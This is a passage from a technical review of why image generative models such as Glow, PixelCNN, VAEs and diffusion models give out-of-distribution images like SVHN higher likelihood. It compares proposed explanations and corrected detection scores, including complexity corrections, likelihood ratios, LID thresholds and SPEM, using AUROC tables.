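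The tabular study found that shrinking the images weakens the paradox in Glow. Going from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16 pixels raised the AUROC from 0.07 to 0.36 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.15 to 0.31 for CelebA against SVHN. Having fewer dimensions could explain part of this, because it makes any reversal less complete, but on its own it could only bring the AUROC closer to 0.5. For CelebA against SVHN, the AUROC rose above 0.5 at the smallest size, so the average advantage per pixel must have changed too. This would be expected if much of SVHN's advantage came from smoothness at the finest scale, which shrinking discards.

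Cai and Li changed the images before training by giving each one an extra channel, made by subtracting a blurred greyscale copy from the unblurred greyscale copy. This channel contains mostly outlines and texture. They attribute the paradox to low-frequency backgrounds and want the model to give more weight to high frequencies. Their explanation largely agrees with the view that fine detail dominates, though the two seem contradictory, because a plain background scores well precisely because it has almost no high-frequency content.

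Their results are weak evidence about the cause, because their score also subtracts the size of the image as a PNG file. That correction alone raised Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.070 to 0.883, and adding the extra channel raised it to 0.915. For LSUN, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.213, and the channel lowered it further, to 0.114. Everything in the channel can be computed from the image, so adding it mainly counts the fine detail a second time. The channel seems to strengthen whatever effect the correction has.

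The choice of OOD images matters as much as any of these edits. Cai and Li also trained a VAE on 128-by-128-pixel CelebA portraits and tested it on photographs of scenes, wildlife and textures. Its uncorrected likelihood detected these as OOD with an average AUROC of 0.952. The photographs are probably more complex than portraits, so both the simplicity view and the local-detail view predict this result.

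### Replacing pixels with learned features

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, that it uses to recognize what the image shows. These features leave out most of the exact pixel detail. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVPs on 1,792 features per image from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The table compares these models' AUROCs with those of RealNVPs trained on pixels.

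| Trained on | OOD images | Pixels | EfficientNet features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0% | 99.99% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 99.99% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.98% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0% | 100.0% |

The flows on features used fully connected networks, so the architecture changed along with the input. But a fully connected RealNVP on principal components of the pixels still assigned high likelihood to out-of-distribution images, which suggests that the features made the difference. Having fewer dimensions cannot explain the difference either, because that RealNVP had only 1,024 inputs.

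SVHN is still the hardest case for the CIFAR-10 model, and the asymmetry between the two datasets remains. One possible reason is that house numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs even in feature space. In the tabular study, the estimated intrinsic dimension of features from another source was 23 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for SVHN. This is consistent with that explanation, although such estimates are rough.

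Järve and colleagues tested diffusion models in the same way, using features from ResNet-18 classifiers trained to recognize the classes in the training set. The probability-flow likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 93.3%, whereas pixel-based diffusion models score close to 6%. It separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 86.5%, whereas pixel likelihoods do little better than guessing.

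The results were much worse for ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. The average AUROC was 52.2% for OOD images similar to the training set and 63.8% for less similar ones. A Gaussian without correlations, fitted to the same features, reached 70.9% and 77.2%. The features therefore contained usable information that the diffusion model's density did not reflect. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or badly tuned for so many classes. Using features instead of pixels does not by itself make likelihood reliable.

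Järve and colleagues' theorem that density is the best score for uniformly distributed OOD data also holds in pixel space. It follows because the density of OOD images, the unknown numerator of p(x | OOD) / p(x), is then constant. But uniformly distributed pixel values produce random noise, which Glow already detects perfectly. Images of house numbers are nothing like uniform noise, so the theorem does not apply to them. It would explain the success of features only if OOD features were spread roughly evenly, which their paper does not show.

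Classifier features also contain outside knowledge, because the classifier learned from images that people labelled. A flow trained on these features succeeds partly because the classifier has already learned which differences between images matter. The flow's success supports the claim that pixel detail causes the paradox, but it does not show that a flow could find the relevant differences by itself.

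### Data that are not images

Tabular data allow a test without a pretrained classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVPs on one class of events from each of two physics datasets, with 15 and 50 columns, and treated the other class as OOD. Likelihood gave AUROCs between 71% and 88%. The larger tabular study, in which the AUROC for likelihood fell below 50% on only one of 47 datasets, suggests that these two datasets were not unusual.

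The study counts a dataset as showing the paradox only if most of the competing detectors beat the flow and the smallest of their winning margins exceeds a threshold, which the study set between 0.3 and 0.6. This is stricter than requiring an AUROC below 0.5, and a single competitor that barely wins disqualifies a dataset. That none of the 47 datasets showed the paradox is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and the number of AUROCs below 0.5 is easier to interpret.

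The study measures how strongly columns depend on each other by dividing a dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of columns. The ratio is at most 0.02 for four standard image datasets but between 0.39 and 0.81 for four of the tables. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 0.5, but this figure means little without the corresponding figure for the other 19 tables.

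The number of dimensions seems to affect the strength of a reversal more than whether one occurs. When the study reduced photographs from 1,024 independent components to 30, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose only from 0.23 to 0.31. With SVHN as the training set, it fell from 0.99 to 0.85. Both moved towards 0.5, as expected if each component contributes a small advantage and there are fewer of them to add up. The reversal persisted at 30 components, which is an ordinary number of columns for a table, so low dimension alone cannot explain why tables rarely show the paradox.

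### Which conditions are necessary or sufficient

A condition is necessary if the paradox never occurs without it, and sufficient if the paradox always occurs with it. The table applies these definitions to the conditions that the rival accounts propose.

| Condition | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling layers | No: continuous flows and PixelCNN++ also show the paradox | No: flows on EfficientNet features rank the datasets correctly |
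| Latents split off at several scales | No: a RealNVP without this still shows it | No: the fully connected Glow keeps the split and ranks FashionMNIST above MNIST |
| Convolution | No: a fully connected RealNVP on principal components shows it | No: a Glow trained on SVHN ranks CIFAR-10 lower |
| OOD images simpler than the training images | Probably, for strong reversals on pixels | No: a VAE trained on FashionMNIST scores Omniglot low |
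| Thousands of dimensions | No: 30 components are enough for a mild reversal | No: a Glow trained on SVHN has as many |

Simplicity comes closest to a necessary condition, because in every decisive reversal between two image datasets, the smoother or plainer one gets the higher likelihood. An image's simplicity does not depend on the network, which explains why so many architectures assign high likelihood to SVHN. But simplicity raises likelihood only if the model applies what it learned about one kind of image to another. The bottleneck, the cycle-mask and the VAE's short code all hinder this, and each can make a simple image score low in a greyscale test.

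For colour photographs, no published change to the architecture alone has made a model assign clearly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 or CelebA than to SVHN. The changes that succeeded either trained the model to assign low likelihood to example outliers or replaced the pixels with features. Either the architectural changes were too small, or the low-level statistics of photographs are so similar that almost any model that fits them well will also fit the house numbers in SVHN. A fully connected flow that fitted CIFAR-10 as well as Glow does could help decide between these explanations, but the fully connected flow that Schirrmeister and colleagues built for greyscale images fitted far worse than its convolutional counterpart.

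## What detection scores built on each explanation show

Most of these explanations suggest a detector. If some property of an image raises its likelihood without making the image more familiar, a score that removes that property's effect should rank familiar images above OOD ones. A high AUROC for such a score favours one explanation over another only if the score would have done worse had that explanation been false. Researchers often treat a score's success as evidence for the explanation behind it. Havtorn and colleagues write that their score's success "gives validity to our hypothesis" about low-level features, and Kamkari and colleagues write that their results "strongly support our geometric explanation".

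### Three corrections on the same flow

Kamkari and colleagues compared three corrected scores on the same spline flow, so differences between models cannot affect the comparison. Two of the scores have the form

log p(x) + λ · m(x)

where m(x) is the correction and λ is its weight. In the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues, m(x) is the compressed size of the image, which compensates complex images for their low likelihood. In the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, m(x) is minus the log-likelihood under a second flow. This flow trains on images with randomly altered pixels and is meant to learn only background statistics. Kamkari and colleagues report both scores at the best weight they found. Their own score, the dual threshold, accepts an image as familiar only if its likelihood and its LID are both high enough.

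| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

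The complexity correction and the likelihood ratio both do worse than plain likelihood when the flow trains on SVHN. On a diffusion model, Goodier and Campbell's comparison of noise levels also drops, from 0.829 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 0.326 when the datasets swap roles. Kamkari and colleagues conclude that such corrections "overfit" to the pairs that show the paradox. Many earlier comparisons left out the pairs on which likelihood already worked, so they could not show this loss. Schirrmeister and colleagues included such pairs in 2020 and found the same loss for a correction based on PNG file size.

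This is a serious practical problem, since users don't know in advance whether unfamiliar images will be simpler or more complex than familiar ones. It is weaker evidence against the explanations. If simplicity raises likelihood, that effect helped the SVHN flow detect CIFAR-10, so removing it should make detection harder.

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh report that the FLIF compressor needs an average of 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for SVHN, so the correction shifts the comparison by 1.26 bits in favour of CIFAR-10. Their PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 scores SVHN higher by an average of 0.99 bits before the correction and lower by 0.27 after it. For a model trained on SVHN, the same shift favours the out-of-distribution images.

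The ratio's AUROCs of 0.302 and 0.099 are harder to explain, because removing background statistics should not make detection worse than guessing. But these figures may be wrong, since Kamkari and colleagues report the same four values for the colour pairs in another test, which uses generated images in place of the test images. Every other score changes between the two tests, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The ratio also varies greatly between models. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, published AUROCs include 0.930 with a PixelCNN, 0.851 with a residual flow and 0.265 with a VAE.

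The dual threshold does not lower AUROC on the reverse pairs, but Kamkari and colleagues calculate AUROC in a way that almost guarantees this. For each false-alarm rate, they choose the pair of thresholds that detects the most OOD images, which requires knowing which images are OOD. Either threshold can be set low enough to have no effect, so the result can hardly be worse than that of the better single score. LID alone gives an AUROC of 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.014 for the reverse pair. The dual threshold therefore matches LID in one direction and likelihood in the other, with no visible gain from combining them.

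A user could instead fix both thresholds in advance, for example so that each rejects 5% of familiar images. The rule might still work well in both directions, but the published AUROCs do not measure its performance with fixed thresholds.

### Comparison with a model of images in general

Schirrmeister and colleagues score each image by its log-likelihood under a Glow trained on the familiar images minus its log-likelihood under a Glow trained on Tiny, the large and varied image collection. This log-likelihood ratio raises the AUROC from 0.088 to 0.939 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only from 0.517 to 0.668 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

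The ratio also works in the reverse direction, detecting CIFAR-10 perfectly when SVHN is the familiar dataset. Correcting by PNG file size instead lowers the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.744. Removing what images have in common therefore does not have to harm detection if the reference model is suitable.

The ratio depends on a small part of the likelihood. Further training on CIFAR-10 improves the Tiny model's score on that dataset by only 0.05 bits per dimension, or about 150 bits per image out of more than 10,000. This fits the view that most of the likelihood reflects features common to all natural images.

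Detection depends heavily on the choice of reference model. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the general Glow with a PixelCNN++ trained on the same Tiny images, the AUROC for SVHN fell to 0.166. PixelCNN++ assigns much higher likelihoods than Glow to CIFAR images, but the gain is smaller on SVHN, so subtracting its score lowers the scores of the familiar images more. The opposite mismatch, a PixelCNN++ for CIFAR-10 and a general Glow, still gave 0.948. Schirrmeister and colleagues conclude that two models of the same kind best cancel each other's biases, which is true on average, although a mismatch can also help.

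However, the ratio should help regardless of what causes the paradox, provided that Tiny resembles the OOD images. The general model then estimates p(x | OOD), which, as explained earlier, a detector needs as well as p(x). A test on brain scans is consistent with this. Likelihood alone separated one type of MRI scan from three others with an AUROC of 0.533. Comparison with the Tiny model raised this to 0.683, and comparison with a Glow trained on all four types raised it to 0.783.

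The outlier loss, which trains the CIFAR-10 model to reject Tiny images, is even less informative about the cause. For each Tiny image x, it adds a multiple of

−log σ((log p_general(x) − log p_in(x)) / T)

to the training loss, where σ is the logistic function and p_in is the density of the CIFAR-10 model. T is 1,000, which keeps large log-likelihood differences from saturating the function. With this loss, the ratio reaches 0.986 for SVHN and 0.845 for CIFAR-100. But an ordinary classifier trained to tell CIFAR-10 from Tiny gets 0.93 and 0.89, without estimating any density. Examples of other images are evidently enough to learn much of the difference.

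### The disputed figures for the complexity correction

Serrà and colleagues first reported a better result for the complexity correction than the one in Kamkari and colleagues' table. Using Glow and FLIF, they got an AUROC of 0.950 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But their paper states that they took the in-distribution scores from CIFAR-10's training images and the OOD scores from SVHN's test images. A model may score its own training images unusually well, which would make OOD images look easier to detect.

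For this reason, Schirrmeister and colleagues don't consider the figures comparable with other work. Serrà and colleagues could not supply their training code or models, so nobody could recompute the scores on test images. Schirrmeister and colleagues' own version, which used CIFAR-10 test images and PNG compression, gave 0.754 for Glow and 0.823 for PixelCNN++.

The training images probably explain only part of the gap. Serrà and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10's test images with its training images, which should give 0.5 in a fair comparison. They got 0.618 with Glow and 0.514 with PixelCNN++. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, removing this shift lowers the SVHN result from 0.950 to about 0.91 for Glow, but only from 0.929 to about 0.92 for PixelCNN++. The rest must come from other differences, such as the compressor.

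The shift matters more when detection is difficult. By the same estimate, Glow's AUROC of 0.736 for CIFAR-100 falls to about 0.63.

Later versions of the correction have produced detection scores of 0.835 on Kamkari and colleagues' flow, 0.833 on Havtorn and colleagues' VAE and 0.794 on Kim and Yoon's residual flow. The correction clearly helps with SVHN, though less than the first figures suggested. The dispute hardly affects the explanation, because its main evidence is the correlation between compressed size and likelihood across many datasets.

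Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh list 0.736 and 0.535 as the complexity score's results for CelebA, but Serrà and colleagues reported those figures for CIFAR-100. For CelebA, they reported 0.863 and 0.776.

The discrepancy is far larger for WAIC, a score from Choi and colleagues that equals the average log-likelihood over several models minus the variance. Published comparisons report an AUROC of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.060 with five Glow models, no better than plain likelihood.

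### Cancelling local detail

A score can also remove local detail without using any other dataset. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh divide the likelihood of their full PixelCNN by that of the version that uses only nearby pixels. They treat the full density as a product of a local and a non-local part,

p_full(x) = p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x) / Z

where Z is a constant, so the ratio is proportional to the non-local part. In practice, its logarithm measures how many bits the model saves by using the rest of the image. As the earlier comparison of the two models showed, this saving is much larger on CIFAR-10 than on CelebA or SVHN.

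| Trained on | OOD images | Full PixelCNN | Full divided by local |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.113 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.602 | 0.949 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.361 | 1.000 |

This is better evidence for the role of local detail than the ratio to Tiny, because both models train on the same images and differ mainly in how much of each image they can use. The CelebA result is especially useful because portraits are not much simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs and take slightly more bits to compress with FLIF. But the score doesn't rule out the simplicity view. If the full and local models both assign higher likelihood to simple images for some other reason, dividing one likelihood by the other removes that effect too. The comparison also leaves out the reverse pairs.

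Havtorn and colleagues use a similar idea in hierarchical VAEs. They subtract two bounds on the log-likelihood:

score(x) = L(x) − L^{>k}(x)

L is the usual ELBO, and L^{>k} is the version described earlier, in which the model predicts the lowest k layers of latents from the layers above. A high score means the image needs its own low-level latents because the higher layers predict them badly. Both bounds contain the unknown log p(x), which cancels, so the score is only a difference between two errors in the latents.

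With one layer replaced, this score separated FashionMNIST from MNIST with an AUROC of 0.984. With two layers replaced, it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.811 in a four-layer VAE and 0.891 in a ten-layer one. However, Havtorn and colleagues chose the k that gave the highest AUROC, and this choice can change which dataset scores as more unusual. In the four-layer VAE with k = 1, the average score is 14.1 bits per dimension for the familiar CIFAR-10 images and 7.6 for SVHN, so CIFAR-10 wrongly scores as more unusual. With k = 2, the averages are 50.6 and 61.4, so SVHN correctly scores as more unusual.

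The dependence on k fits the idea that information specific to the training set lies in the higher layers. It also means that k could be chosen to suit the test. Havtorn and colleagues suggest computing the score for every k in practice and using the one that departs furthest from its usual values on familiar images. They acknowledge that the score would probably fail on OOD images that differed only in low-level statistics.

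### Detection when the flow receives only noise

Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM (Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation), shows most clearly why a working detector may reveal little about the cause of the high likelihoods. Kim and Yoon attribute them to the low entropy of the OOD images, so SPEM raises entropy by adding noise. It adds more noise to images that look less familiar, then scores the noisy images with a flow.

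SPEM uses ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to set how much noise to add. It compares the classifier's features for the test image with those of all the training images and takes the highest similarity as λ. The noise has a standard deviation of (1 − λ)α, where α is a constant. A second version, SPEM-noise, gives the flow only the noise, without the image. The table also shows the result of using λ alone.

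| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | SPEM | SPEM-noise | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM-noise works because the strength of the noise encodes the similarity. With α = 0.1, an image with a similarity of 0.9 becomes noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and one with a similarity of 0.7 becomes noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, so its ranking largely reproduces the ranking by similarity. A formula that measured only variance should do about as well as the flow, because 3,072 noise values are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 1.3%.

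Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, not the subject of an image, determines the order of likelihoods. The experiment confirms that a flow ranks strong noise below weak noise, but a Gaussian fitted to photographs would do the same. It does not explain why the flow scores clean house numbers above animals and vehicles, because SPEM-noise includes neither.

The SPEM paper does not claim that SPEM beats similarity alone. To test whether the flow adds anything, one experiment replaced the similarities with random values that separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of only 0.759. SPEM raised this to 0.816, so the flow did contribute. But the same flow's plain likelihood separates that pair with an AUROC of 0.997, so the noise had destroyed most of the information.

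A correction can therefore restore the expected order by adding a useful signal, even if it doesn't remove the cause of the reversal. The same concern applies to LID and file size. LID alone matches the dual threshold on SVHN, and flagging smaller files, with no other signal, separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of about 0.92.

Graham and colleagues' diffusion detector adds noise to an image at 100 levels, reconstructs it each time, and averages two measures of the error. These are the squared pixel error and the difference in features from AlexNet, an image classifier. The detector scores 0.979 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A version that uses only the pixel error at a single noise level scores 0.378, so the success may depend partly on what AlexNet learned from other images.

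### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN is a poor test of the explanations because the two datasets differ in so many ways. SVHN's images of house numbers compress to smaller files and have lower local intrinsic dimension (LID), smoother local detail and a distinctive layout. A correction based on any of these properties can succeed.

CIFAR-100 is much harder to tell from CIFAR-10. Its images come from a similar source and compress to almost the same size, so a score has to separate them mainly by the objects they show. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

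| Score | Plain likelihood | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Dual threshold, Kamkari and colleagues | 0.521 | 0.562 |
| PNG correction, Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.517 | 0.573 |
| Glow's final scale alone | 0.517 | 0.600 |
| Ratio to the Tiny model | 0.517 | 0.668 |
| Ratio to the Tiny model, with the outlier loss | 0.517 | 0.845 |

The first four corrections help only a little, and the last uses examples of other images in training. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, even the ratio with the outlier loss reaches only 0.598. Removing low-level influences evidently does not produce a good detector of unfamiliar objects. Either these models learn little about objects, or the scores fail to extract what they learn.

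Flipped images are another hard test because flipping changes neither the colours nor the differences between neighbouring pixels. Graham and colleagues found that their diffusion detector identified upside-down portraits with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.579 for Glow's likelihood. On upside-down CIFAR-10 images, the diffusion detector reached only 0.632. No score did much better than guessing on mirrored CIFAR-10 images, which hardly counts against them because a mirrored photograph of a car is as ordinary as the original.

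Testing Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's ratio on CIFAR-100 would be especially informative, because simplicity could not easily explain a success there. They left out this test because CIFAR-100 shares some classes with the training data, but one could remove those classes first. A high AUROC would suggest that the model had learned about objects but that local detail had obscured this in its likelihoods, while a value near 0.5 would suggest that the ratio's success on SVHN came from layout.

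Kamkari and colleagues tested how well two corrections distinguish a FashionMNIST flow's own samples from MNIST digits. The complexity correction gave an AUROC of 0.044 and the dual threshold gave 0.999. This seems to favour the geometric account, since simplicity does not explain why generated clothing scores so far below real clothing. But the two methods also combine their signals differently. The complexity correction adds file size to the log-likelihood, so a large enough likelihood gap can outweigh the difference in file size, whereas the dual threshold can reject an image on its LID alone.

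A fairer comparison would use file size in place of LID in the dual threshold, with both thresholds fixed in advance. If file size did equally well, LID's success would not be evidence for geometry over simplicity. A stricter test would compare only CIFAR-10 and SVHN images with equal file sizes. If LID still separated them, it would be measuring something that file size does not capture, as the geometric account requires.
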